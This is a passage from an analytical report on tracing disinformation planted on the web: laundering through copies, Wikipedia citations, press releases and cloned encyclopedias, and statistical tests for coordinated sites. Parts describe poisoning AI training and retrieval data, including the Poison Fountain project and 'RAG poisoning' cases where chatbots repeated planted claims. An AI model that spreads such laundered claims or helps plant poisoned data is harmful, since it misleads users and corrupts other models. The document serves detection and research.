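| Same names and numbers, few new ones | Rarely | Yes |
| Same factual error | Rarely, unless an official source made it | Yes |
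| Same invented detail | No | Yes, if the source was false |
| Same mistranslated name | Rarely | Yes, after machine translation |
| Same instruction to slant the text | No | Hardly ever |

If a local newspaper paid for agency reports and had a language model rewrite them, its articles would contain the same names, errors and sometimes mistranslations as those of other subscribers. Unlike the CopyCop sites, the newspaper could show a contract with the agency and would not need to invent authors.

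An operator can also give a language model the claim and ask for a new article for each site, with different names and details, so that the pages have no common original. Metales and colleagues tried to simulate this by inserting the same lie into pairs of independent news articles. Their test linked 1.0% of these pairs, compared with 1.2% of the pairs that carried true claims. The design made this result almost inevitable, because the articles around the lie really were independent. Articles that one model wrote from the same instructions might have more in common, but a comparison that finds only the claim in common can't distinguish them from articles by people who believe it.

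## What passing through legitimate sites removes

Laundering puts an article on sites that the operator doesn't own, so an investigator who looks up the sites' hosting finds someone other than the operator. The text can stay exactly the same. Rewriting the article, by contrast, changes its wording but not the operator's servers or registration records.

*The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024) compares the process to money laundering, in which criminals get money into the financial system, move it between accounts and finally buy something that looks legitimate. The equivalent steps for web content are placement, republication and citation by a trusted source. In one Soviet campaign, the KGB used an Indian newspaper to claim that the AIDS virus came from a US government laboratory in Maryland. Other outlets repeated the claim, some unaware of its origin,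 and it eventually reached the CBS Evening News.

Some cases skip a step. A Wikipedia editor who cites a planted page directly doesn't need anyone to republish it first. The intermediaries may also act in good faith. If an independent site copies a planted article because its owner finds it interesting, evidence about that owner reveals little about who planted the article. What an investigator can still find depends on the route:

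| Route | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated site copies the article | The operator's host and registration, and often the low readership | The same text on an earlier page, the author's name, links back |
| A trusted site links to the planted page | The planted wording, if the writer only reports the claim | The link in the page's code |
| A Wikipedia editor cites the planted page | The operator's host and registration, and the low readership | The reference, the editor's account, the time of the edit |
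| A newspaper's subdomain carries a press release | The operator's host and registration, and the low readership | Identical text elsewhere, the name of the distribution service |
| The operator clones an encyclopedia | Unusual text, since most pages are ordinary copies | The host and registration, and the differences from the original |

### RT articles on unrelated sites

The European Union banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in March 2022. To find out where its articles still appeared, Schafer and colleagues collected 1,547 of them from RT's English site in 2023: all 490 opinion pieces and another 1,057 articles with "Zelensky" or "NATO" in the headline. Opinion pieces have distinctive headlines and named authors, so a copy that doesn't credit RT but keeps the author's name is still easy to trace.

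The researchers searched for copies with the Information Laundromat, once as if from the United States and once as if from Belgium. This returned more than 60,000 addresses on 3,600 domains. To discard false matches, they used gestalt matching, which finds the longest passage that two texts share, then the longest shared passages on either side of it, and so on. The standard formula is

similarity = 2K / (length of text 1 + length of text 2)

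where K is the total length of the shared passages. A complete copy can score well below 100%. If a page contains all 4,000 characters of an article along with 2,000 characters of menus and other headlines, the score is 8,000 / 10,000, or 80%.

Schafer and colleagues dropped domains with an average score below 60%. Domains averaging between 60% and 70% needed at least three matching pages, and those between 70% and 80% needed at least two. After they removed five domains that matched only a short item about Finland joining NATO, 386 remained. They estimate that at most about 20 of these would fail a closer check, and they expect that they missed more copiers than they wrongly included. For example, they excluded the financial blog Zero Hedge because its average was too low, although they confirmed by hand that it carried RT articles. They seem to have applied the 60% threshold inconsistently,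 since their list includes Telegram's domain t.me with an average of 56.7%.

The searches from Belgium returned copies on 321 of the 386 domains but did not return RT's own site. At least 88 of the domains were news aggregators, many of which name their sources. Others hid the origin. The San Francisco Telegraph replaced the credit with its own name, and Kigali Daily News attributed every article in its Ukraine war section to one reporter, whose portrait was a stock photo.

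In such cases, hosting and registration records lead to the copier, and only occasionally to RT. The exception was swentr.site ("rtnews" backwards), which RT's parent company registered three days after the ban. Four other domains had pages that looked like RT's. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, showed that one had once sold formal dresses and another painkillers. All four now had the same Chinese lottery advertisement as their home page, which suggests one operator, but the researchers found no connection to RT.

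Low readership can also disappear as a signature when a popular site republishes planted content. The website of the British conspiracy theorist David Icke, which also carried RT articles, had more than a million visits in March 2024.

Links sometimes preserve the route an article took between sites. Some of the articles on Icke's site linked to the American site Infowars, which linked to RT. Zero Hedge linked one RT columnist's name to a copy of his article on another blog, which linked his name to swentr.site. An investigator can follow such a chain back to its start unless a site has left out its link.

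Altering a copy can also give it a new distinguishing trait. In an earlier investigation, Schafer's organisation, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, found more than 150 fake American local news sites, some of which carried RT articles. One named after Little Rock, Arkansas, had changed "classified materials" to "delicate supplies", and a sister site named after Albuquerque published the same altered text under a different invented author. The odd phrase would link these two sites even if hundreds of others had copied the original.

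Schafer and colleagues could not determine why the sites copied RT or whether RT knew. Fewer than half of the domains they checked for advertising or other income had any. This makes profit a less likely motive for the rest, but it doesn't show that they were part of a campaign, since people also copy articles they agree with. The researchers concede that a site that openly credits RT could compare itself to the thousands of newspapers that print Associated Press reports.

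### Links from trusted sites

A writer who cites a planted page usually repeats its claim without copying its text. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that helped develop the Laundromat, looked for such citations of the Pravda network. Its *Link by link* (2025) identifies 919 outside sites that linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts then examined one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English.

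They found that 81% of these pages treated the Pravda article as credible and did not disclose its origin. Another 11% mentioned that the source was Russian, 3% identified it as part of an information operation, and 5% had the link in a marginal place such as the comments. The sites that treated the network as credible included *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*.

ISD examined only sites that had linked to the network, so the 81% doesn't measure how many news outlets trust it. More than three quarters of those sites were commentary sites, a category that includes personal blogs. The figure also depends on what counts as credible treatment. An article that links to a Pravda page only for a Russian official's statement could be counted as treating the network as credible if it doesn't explain what the site is.

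ISD also reports that pages treating the network as credible received more than 22,000 reactions and shares on social media, while pages exposing it received roughly 9,500. But the first group contained about 245 pages and the second about nine, so the pages exposing the network averaged more than 1,000 reactions and shares each, compared with about 90 for the others. One popular article could account for the difference.

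The Pravda address remains in the citing page's code, so an investigator can collect every page that contains it. But text extraction for a training dataset usually discards the address. The claim then appears in the dataset under the magazine's name, and dropping the Pravda domains, as the developers of TildeOpen did, doesn't remove it. To trace the claim, an investigator has to go back to the raw page.

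Link patterns can help distinguish independent writers from a coordinated group. Independent writers normally find different articles at different times, whereas a group promoting a page may link to it from many small sites within days. A news event can produce a similar burst of links, so the better evidence is a set of sites that keep linking to the same pages on unrelated subjects.

A count of links is a poor measure of how many people endorse a source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts on X) that link to Pravda sites. Most cited the sites to refute a claim or point out its Russian origin. About 25 dealt with the false story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood celebrities.

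### References in Wikipedia

DFRLab and its partner CheckFirst also searched Wikipedia for links to the network and found 1,907 on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 and Ukrainian 580, together almost four fifths of the total, while English had 133 and French 28. Editors added these links faster after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

DFRLab interprets the pattern as strategic, pointing to months with unusually many links and to biographies of the same people in several languages. Both have ordinary explanations. Editors often translate an article together with its references, so one careless citation can spread to several languages without any plan. The busiest months DFRLab lists for the Russian edition (October 2022, May and July 2023, and September 2024) don't overlap with those for the Ukrainian edition (December 2022, September 2023 and January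 2024), which is weak evidence against a single schedule.

The most frequently cited domain was crimea-news.com, one of the older local portals in Portal Kombat. An editor looking for a source on a local election or a festival could easily have found it by searching. Many of the Ukrainian articles documented Russian losses and used words such as "invasion", which someone working for the network would have had little reason to write.

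The accounts that added the links would be better evidence of coordination than the number of links. Wikipedia normally keeps a public record of each edit's time and account, so an investigator can check who added the 133 English links. Coordination would be likely if three accounts added most of them and did little else. If a hundred accounts with long and varied histories each added one or two, most of the links would probably be organic. DFRLab doesn't report this breakdown.

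VIGINUM traced one addition, the December 2023 edit to the French Wikipedia article on the Red Sea operation, to an account. The edit cited two Pravda pages that republished text from two pro-Russian Telegram channels, where it first appeared. VIGINUM does not claim that the account belonged to the network. An investigator could test this by looking at the account's other edits, especially whether it had added links to Pravda sites in unrelated articles. Outsiders have to rely on behaviour because only a few trusted volunteers can see the IP addresses behind registered accounts.

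Readers can easily find a statement's reference on Wikipedia, but dataset builders commonly remove footnotes when they convert an article to plain text, and a model then learns the statement as Wikipedia's. Some developers also give Wikipedia extra weight in training. In the figures DFRLab cites for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of 499 billion tokens, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the training mix, so a statement in Wikipedia counted about five times as much as its share of the collected text would suggest.

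### Press releases on newspaper subdomains

An operator can also pay for distribution. In 2022 the security company Mandiant described a campaign it called HaiEnergy, which published pro-Chinese articles on fake news sites that used infrastructure from Shanghai Haixun, a public relations firm. Mandiant reported the next year that the campaign had also placed articles on subdomains of real American news outlets through two press release services, Times Newswire and World Newswire. Many of the Paperwall domains link to Times Newswire.

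Haixun is one of the firms that Google groups under the name Glassbridge. In November 2024 Google reported that it had blocked more than 1,000 of the group's sites from Google News and its Discover feed since 2022. A fake outlet's own domain is easy to block, but a press release on a newspaper's subdomain is harder to block without also blocking material the newspaper wants to publish.

Many newspapers let an outside company fill a section such as markets.example.com with share prices and press releases. The newspaper owns the domain, so the registration record shows a respectable publisher that may have held the name for decades. The subdomain often points to the supplier's server, and an investigator who searches passive DNS for that address will find many other newspapers that use the same supplier. None of these records identifies the party that paid for the release. Traffic estimates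 for the whole domain also include the newspaper's own readers.

An investigator can treat each subdomain as a separate site to avoid mistaking the newspaper's reputation for the press release's. Schafer and colleagues did this when they counted RT copies, so several sections of the religious news aggregator Shafaqna appeared separately in their results.

The text usually survives, because distribution services send the same release to many outlets at almost the same time. Copies are therefore easy to find, but ordinary companies' quarterly results spread in the same way. Among press releases, a word-for-word match therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish planted releases from ordinary ones. It is more useful to check who issued the release and whether that organisation exists. A release that carries the name of the Chinese broadcaster CGTN is advertising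 by a known party, but the same text issued under the name of an invented institute is an attempt to hide the source. If the release names no issuer, the distribution service's customer records may be the only way to find out who paid.

### Cloned encyclopedias and invented institutes

Leaked files from the Social Design Agency describe plans to imitate a trusted site instead of passing through one. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the agency planned copies of Wikipedia that it could edit as it liked. For Armenia, it proposed to clone Wikipedia, track which pages attracted the most readers and insert its own claims into them. One page would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The proposal promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so this project was meant for people as well as chatbots.

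Press accounts of the German project agree on its size but differ on its status and quotas:

| Account | The 200,000 pages | Monthly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and Bengani, for Bloomberg | Already created, according to a plan dated 15 January 2026 | 100 edited articles aimed at search engines, and six AI platforms to "train" |
| T-Online, a German news site, as relayed by osna.fm | Servers running, websites in preparation | About 500 articles edited by hand, and 200 optimised for search |

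osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* is a second-hand account, and so is Zaikova, in *Bloomberg*, a summary for the Ukrainian outlet Babel that describes the 200,000 pages as planned. Since Zaikova relies on the Bloomberg report, her wording is no independent evidence against it. The different descriptions would fit together if software had copied the pages to a server but the public sites had not yet opened.

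The target of 500 hand-edited articles is consistent with either figure for search, but 100 and 200 can't both be the complete monthly target for articles aimed at search engines. The outlets may have used different documents, or the agency may have counted separate tasks. None of the accounts shows that the agency met these targets.

Whichever quota is right, most pages in the database would be unedited. At 500 different articles a month, the editors would reach 6,000 in a year, or 3% of the 200,000. At 100 a month, they would reach 0.6%. An investigator who sampled 20 pages at random after a year would have a 54% chance of seeing no edited page at the higher rate, and 89% at the lower one. The site would look like one of the many harmless copies of Wikipedia, whose licence allows anyone to reuse its text.

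A near-duplicate search would find the copied articles, but the changes would barely affect their similarity scores. If an editor inserts a 60-word paragraph into the middle of a 2,000-word article that repeats no phrases, the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.97. Under the Olmo rule, the altered article could replace the original in the dataset if the crawler visited it later.

An investigator can compare the clone with old versions of the same Wikipedia article. The version with the fewest differences shows roughly when the operator copied the text, and the remaining differences show what the operator changed. Baker and Bengani found an example on spyurk.cyou, an Armenian site. Its page on the Armenian diaspora appeared to come from the Russian Wikipedia, but without the references to the end of the Soviet Union.

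The operator owns the clone, so the hosting and registration evidence remains. Spyurk.cyou shared an IP address with two similar sites, and all three dated from January 2026. In its proposal, the agency recommended hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company that hosted spyurk.cyou had an office there. The match is suggestive but imperfect, because the proposal's metadata give a date of 14 April, three months after the sites appeared. The proposal may describe work that had already begun.

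Image credits provide a stronger connection. Sites run by SNG-Media, a group that works with the agency according to one of the leaked brochures, credited pictures to spyurk.cyou even though the same pictures were on Wikipedia, Shutterstock or social media. An independent editor would probably have credited one of those better-known sources. Someone who wanted the clone to look like a reference work had a reason to credit the clone instead.

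There is also good evidence that the files are genuine. They contain screenshots of 42 websites in the operation's publishing system. Old DNS records confirm that the sites existed, and almost all of them used the same Russian IP address, which also appears in the documents. A forger would have had to know about these records or find sites that matched them.

Wikimedia Foundation lawyer Jacob Rogers doubts that such clones can last, because they need many editors to stay current. According to osna.fm, the German database was supposed to update itself, so it could partly solve this problem by copying Wikipedia's changes. Copying and slanted editing alone don't amount to planting. Ruwiki, a Russian encyclopedia launched in 2023, copied Wikipedia and rewrote politically sensitive pages, including one that now calls the Bucha massacre a "provocation". But it openly carries a Russian brand, so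 it doesn't pretend to be an independent foreign source.

The agency also planned fake research institutes. One site, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added a conclusion that is not in the paper, that Europe was in an economic and political crisis. A reader or chatbot that sees only the summary may trust it because it cites a real institute. The paper is public, so comparing it with the summary exposes the addition.

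Chatbots may use a site that only looks credible as a source. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five AI models. According to InternetUA, about one answer in six supported or reinforced claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation founded by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Another 31% used its claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral presented a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power plants as true and cited the foundation as its source.

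Demos calls the placement of false material on credible-looking sites "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up texts before it answers. In the Mistral case, the model cited the foundation directly rather than a legitimate intermediary, so an investigator could identify the source from the answer. If the answer had cited a newspaper that repeated the story, the investigator would have had to trace the newspaper's source first.

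### Dating the first appearance

Tracing a source means finding out which page was first. Publishers usually print a date, but they can change it. Old captures in a web archive are more reliable because the archive sets their time. If an archive has one capture of a page without the text and a later one with it, the text appeared between the two:

last capture without the text < first appearance ≤ first capture with the text

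If no earlier capture exists, the domain's registration date can serve as a rough lower limit on when the page was published. An investigator can be sure which of two pages came first only if their possible publication intervals don't overlap. Suppose a blog lacked a claim on 1 March and had it on 20 March, while a newspaper lacked it on 10 March and had it on 12 March. The newspaper has the earlier capture of the claim, but the blog could have published it first.

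Trusted sites tend to look like the origin of a claim in web archives because archives visit popular sites more often. Suppose an archive visits a newspaper every hour and an obscure site once every 30 days, and the obscure site publishes a claim two days before the newspaper. The archive has about a 7% chance of visiting the obscure site during those two days, so in about 93% of such cases the newspaper would have the earlier capture even though it published second.

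The date printed on a page may not show when the page was first published. A site may copy an article together with its original date, replace the date at every update, or backdate the page. Time zones can also make two accurate timestamps appear in the wrong order. In winter, an article marked 10:00 in Moscow is published an hour before one marked 08:00 in London on the same day.

A search engine may not show the page where a text first appeared. The Laundromat collects only the first 40 results from each engine, and engines may rank obscure or copied pages lower. Legal blocks can also remove the original from the results. In January 2023, researchers in the EU searched Bing for an RT article about Edward Snowden. Bing had blocked the original, and the top three results were copies on other sites. Someone who didn't know about the block could have mistaken one of the copies for the source.

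Schafer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with RT's own articles. But an outside columnist may publish a piece on a personal blog before RT prints it, and a site that copied the blog would still match the RT version. The assumption that matching text was copied from RT is safer for news articles that RT's staff wrote.

Timestamps from a platform are better evidence because neither the planter nor the copier controls them. Telegram and Wikipedia record when someone posted or edited a text, so the order in VIGINUM's Red Sea case should be easy to check. But the timestamp on the earliest version an investigator finds gives only the latest possible date of origin, because an operator can send a text privately to a blogger or delete the original once others have copied it.

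### Volunteers who serve one party's material

Poison Fountain is a harder case because the hosts are real, independent and willing. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, citing the technology site *The Register*, reports that the project gives website owners links to faulty training data that they can hide in their pages. The data is mainly code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's stated aim, according to its website, is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The claim that its members work for major American AI companies comes from one unnamed source.

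*Discourse Poison Fountain* provides independent evidence that volunteers can serve the material. It documents a plugin for Discourse, a popular program for running online forums. The plugin's developer isn't affiliated with the project. The plugin fetches text from the project's service and publishes it under the forum's own address, in links that human readers can't see. Together with the 14 captures of Poison Fountain text in the Common Crawl snapshots from the first half of 2026, this is good evidence that the service worked and that a crawler sometimes copied its output. This evidence doesn't establish how many sites took part or whether the text harmed any model.

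Almost every sign of common control is absent. The forums have different owners, hosts and registration dates, and some may have had an active readership for years. They all run Discourse, but so do thousands of unrelated forums, so the shared software doesn't indicate common control. The service promises a practically endless supply of text, and the plugin replaces its stored copies at least once a day, so two forums may rarely serve the same page.

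The plugin's addresses are easier to recognise because they all begin with /dpf/ followed by a random name. By default, the plugin lists them in the forum's robots.txt file as pages that crawlers should not visit, so an investigator can search robots.txt files for that entry to find likely participants. This fails if the forum's owner turns off the entry or if a different plugin uses different addresses. The investigator can also request samples from the service and look for similar faulty code on pages where it has no obvious purpose, such as a gardening forum's.

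The default settings also make intent harder to judge. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never reaches the faulty text, so a forum owner may only want to punish crawlers that ignore the rules. Common Crawl instructs its crawler to obey robots.txt, which suggests that the 14 captures came from sites with other settings or a different setup. The project's founders want to damage AI models, but a volunteer may have installed the plugin only to protect a server.

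That motive is common among site owners who have nothing to do with Poison Fountain. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that generates nonsense for unwanted crawlers to make scraping unprofitable. Sites that use iocaine run the same software but each generates its own text, whereas Poison Fountain's hosts receive theirs from one supplier. An analyst may not be able to tell the two apart from a single crawled page of nonsense, but can by comparing the page with a sample of the supplier's text.

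Volunteers can also write the material themselves. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members post false stories written as personal experience. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated their claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. These posts need no common text or supplier, and they appear on one of the most visited sites on the web. They still share an invented claim, and the accounts that post it may also be active in the group. If the members had planned the story in a private chat, an investigator would have only the claim, the accounts and the times of their posts.

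## How much several signatures prove together

A suspected site may share a server with one known planted site, a template with another and several articles with both. An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of these traits to get the strength of the combined evidence, but only if the traits are independent, which they often aren't on the web.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose that a collection contains 10,000 organic sites for every planted one, and that a site has three traits with likelihood ratios of 50, 20 and 100. These numbers are illustrative. If the traits are independent, the odds that the site is planted are

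(1 / 10,000) × 50 × 20 × 100 = 10

or 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. But suppose the trait with the ratio of 100 is a site template that always brings the other two traits with it. Those two then add nothing, and the odds are

(1 / 10,000) × 100 = 1/100

or 1 to 100. The same three matches now leave the site almost certainly organic.

Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. For two traits A and B, the combined ratio is

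LR(A and B) = [P(A | planted) / P(A | organic)] × [P(B | A, planted) / P(B | A, organic)]

If A is a template and B is the icon that comes with it, the second fraction measures how much evidence the icon adds once the investigator knows about the template. The fraction is 1 if nobody can change the icon. If 90% of planted sites with the template keep the icon, but only 30% of organic ones do, the fraction is 3.

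An investigator can check for dependence by counting how many organic sites have all the traits. Suppose three traits occur on 1%, 2% and 0.5% of organic sites. If they were independent, one organic site in a million would have all three. If one in a thousand actually does, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, however rare each trait is by itself.

### Outliers across many properties

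Search engines faced a similar problem in the early 2000s with web spam, pages that exist only to mislead their ranking programs. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, looked for pages whose measurable properties were far from those of the web at large. The three Microsoft researchers describe these properties in a patent application, *Content evaluation* (2006). It mentions community sites as legitimate outliers, and the other properties have innocent explanations too:

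| Property | Outlier | Organic pages with the same trait |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | Very long, or full of dots, dashes and digits | Addresses that a cloud service generates |
| Host names per IP address | Thousands or millions on one address | Community sites that give each member a host name |
| Host-machine ratio | A page links to many host names on few servers | A blog that links to others on its platform |
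| Incoming or outgoing links | Far more pages than expected have exactly the same number | Sites where a menu links every page to every other |
| Word count | Almost no variation across a site | Weather and exchange rate pages |
| Change over time | Most of the text changes between downloads | News front pages |
| Near-duplicates | Very large clusters | Product descriptions |

The blog post *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011) summarises data from two crawls. Researchers inspected 751 pages by hand from a crawl of 150 million addresses and found 61 spam pages (8.1%). In a crawl of 429 million pages, they found 37 spam pages in a sample of 535 (6.9%). These percentages are base rates, the share of spam among all pages, whereas a test's hit rate is the share of spam among the pages it flags.

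Fetterly and colleagues describe outliers as highly likely to be spam. In an example from the patent application, 369,457 pages have exactly 1,001 incoming links, although the general pattern predicts only 2,000 such pages. If all the surplus pages are spam and the expected ones are not, 99.5% of these pages are spam. But the count is evidence only that something produced pages in bulk. About 369 sites of 1,002 pages each, with every page linking to all the others on its site, would produce about the same count whatever their purpose.

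Checking more properties finds more spam but also causes more false alarms. Suppose that for each of eight properties (counting incoming and outgoing links separately), 1% of organic sites are outliers. If the properties are independent, 7.7% of organic sites are outliers on at least one, but only about 5 in 100,000 on three or more. The second figure is probably far too low, because a program that fills one template thousands of times, as a shop's catalogue software does, can produce near-duplicates, uniform word counts and identical numbers of links all at once.

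A classifier trained on labelled pages can learn which traits occur together, so it doesn't have to assume that they are independent. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, in *Detecting Spam Web Pages Through Content Analysis*, combined several new tests in this way and correctly identified 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2%) in a collection of 17,168 pages, 13.8% of which were spam. If such a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages (an assumed rate), its likelihood ratio would be 86, and 93% of its flags in this collection would be correct. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Lower prior odds are part of why the disinformation classifier that Hounsel and colleagues tested on new domains lost most of its precision.

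### Building a coordination network

Testing each site separately misses traits that are suspicious only because several sites share them. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for comparing Twitter accounts with each other. An investigator can apply it to websites, using shared links, icons or articles instead of posts.

One of their five case studies concerns the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation targeted by a disinformation campaign during the Syrian civil war. They used data on 11,669 accounts from April 2018 to March 2019, and conjectured that coordinated accounts would retweet many of the same posts. They listed the posts each account had retweeted and excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets. They then gave each retweeted post a TF-IDF weight, so that a post many accounts retweeted counted for less,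 and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of accounts. They kept only the 0.5% of links with the highest similarity, and grouped all accounts that these links joined, directly or through other accounts.

The resulting network included one group that retweeted attacks on the White Helmets and another that retweeted messages supporting them. The method finds accounts that act alike, but it doesn't show whether their purpose is malicious. It also doesn't show that the groups are coordinated, because a rule that keeps the top 0.5% of links keeps some even if every account acts independently. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting the groups by hand and suggest a formal test against chance as future work.

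In another case study, on the 2018 US midterm elections, the researchers looked for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They expected this sign to survive paraphrasing, since a campaign that rewords its messages would still want to reach the same audiences. The largest group they found on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a message after each death from gun violence. The app explains why the posts matched, but the matching hashtags don't show whether one person controlled the accounts or 404 people chose to use the app.

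Another study of the White Helmets is closer to the problem of planted websites. In *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020) linked accounts that had posted texts more than 70% similar within ten seconds of each other. To reduce false alarms, they kept only accounts with at least two such matches. They called one group a factory of news websites. Its accounts posted the same headline with links to different domains, and the sites were identical except for the address and the name in the banner.

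The ten-second limit matters because readers can produce identical posts by clicking the share button on a news article. For one headline, the researchers found eight posts with the text that the *New York Times* button generates, spread over more than 16 hours with no two in the same minute. The day before, a group of accounts using an automation service had posted a similar text about 24 times within one minute. Such a burst is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of a disinformation campaign, because the links in such groups led to well-known newspapers or to blogs that linked to them.

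*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind a related method, which is that independent accounts often share the same link but are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short time. This reasoning is much weaker for news sites, because two newspapers that subscribe to the same agency publish the same stories at nearly the same time every day.

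### What chance would produce

A null model is a set of assumptions about how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. To calculate the p-value of an observed match between accounts, researchers simulate this behaviour many times and find the proportion of simulations that produce a match at least as close.

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) randomly reassigned hashtags, links and retweeted posts among accounts while preserving, at least approximately, each account's activity and each item's popularity. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, so most random reassignments made the more active pair more alike than it actually was. Two accounts that each use 500 hashtags will share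 many of the popular ones by chance, just as two busy news sites will share many stories.

The researchers also combined evidence from hashtags, links and retweets by multiplying the p-values. The product is not itself a p-value, even if the indicators are independent. With two independent p-values of 0.1, the product is 0.01, but the probability of a product that small by chance is

0.01 × (1 − ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056

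If the second indicator always has the same p-value as the first, the probability is 0.1, because the second adds no information. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators are not independent and use the products only to rank accounts. With the best of eight versions, the average AUC over nine operations was about 0.75. It ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the ranking was worse than chance. Silva and colleagues' null model also does not account for topics, so people with a common interest can look coordinated.

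The choice of null model can change the conclusion. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four of them on 26 operations that platforms had identified. They examined seven types of action, such as sharing a link, and tested whether accounts acted on the same items unusually close together in time. For each combination of an operation and a type of action, they estimated whether the signal was strong enough for a fast algorithm to detect. They also measured, with the F1 score, how well one such algorithm recovered the known accounts:

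| Timing that the null model preserves | Signal strong enough | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the period in which anyone performed that type of action | 84% | 0.36 |
| Each account's active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | 54% | 0.24 |
| How quickly each item spread | 36% | 0.18 |

The models that preserve the least of the observed data find operations best, but they also flag ordinary habits as coordination. Preserving how quickly each item spread avoids many of these false alarms, but it also makes real coordination look ordinary. If only two accounts ever shared a link, their two posts are the only record of how it spread, so their timing can't look unusual. An investigator who models the popularity of news stories has the same problem, because a story planted on 200 sites looks popular.

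A dense cluster of links is poor evidence by itself. With the null model that preserves dates and usual hours, the signal was too weak to detect reliably in 51 combinations. In 47 of these, a search still found a group significantly denser than expected by chance, but only 15 of these groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random group of the same size would. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all types of action, the group the fast algorithm found was mostly control accounts under every null model. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, had found that the evidence for coordination between different states' operations disappeared once the comparison included ordinary accounts.

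Even the F1 scores may be too high. The platforms had already caught all of these operations, so the collection may lack operations that hid better. Investigators who calibrate their methods on the Pravda network and Paperwall face the same bias.

### A franchise of local news sites

Suppose a company owns 40 local news sites. They share a server, a certificate, a template, an advertising ID and many articles, so a coordination network would join them into one tight cluster. All these matches are evidence of common ownership, which the company may state on every page. Once the investigator knows that one company owns the sites, further technical matches barely change the odds that the content was planted (their likelihood ratio is close to 1), because honest publishers also share infrastructure and articles to save money.

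The prior odds also change, because the right comparison is with other jointly owned news sites, not the whole web. Suppose, again for illustration, that one in 20 groups of such sites is planted, and that 80% of planted groups but only 10% of honest ones fail to name their owner. A group with no named owner then has odds of 8 to 19 of being planted, or a probability of about 30%. To go further, the investigator has to look for original reporting and corrections of past errors. Even then, a franchise with one owner and a political purpose is hard to classify. If it names its owner, it isn't pretending to be independent, but few readers may look for the name.

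### An agency story on a thousand sites

If an investigator treats every copy of an agency story as separate evidence, even a likelihood ratio barely above 1 for each copy adds up to seemingly overwhelming evidence. With a ratio of 1.1 for each of the 999 copies after the first, the product is about 2 × 10^41. This calculation wrongly counts one event 999 times, since the agency sent out the story only once.

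Weighting by popularity corrects much of this. Silva and colleagues use the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 sites, a story on 1,000 of them has a weight of 2.4, and a story on only three has 8.1. The similarity calculation multiplies the two sites' weights for each shared story, so the rare story adds about 11 times as much before the adjustment for the sites' total output. Two sites that repeatedly share stories found almost nowhere else are therefore much more suspicious than two of the thousand subscribers, though they may both subscribe to a small specialist agency.

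### Reworded pages on unrelated hosts

An operator who puts 250 reworded pages on 250 unrelated hosts leaves neither matching text nor matching infrastructure. If the pages contain a trigger, an exact search may find it. If they only spread an opinion, the investigator has to rely on weak similarities between pages, such as shared names and numbers.

Iannucci and colleagues calculated how strong such similarities have to be for a group of k accounts among n to be detectable. They give each pair a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages 0 for independent pairs. The signal strength μ is the average score within the group. No test is reliable if μ is below

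min{ √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), √2 × n / k² }

and the fast tests they examined work if μ is above

min{ √n / (k − 1), √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) }

If hosts take the place of accounts and k is 250, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Hosts in the search | No reliable test below | Fast tests work above |
|---|---|---|
| 33.1 million (Common Crawl, August 2026) | 0.31 | 23.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

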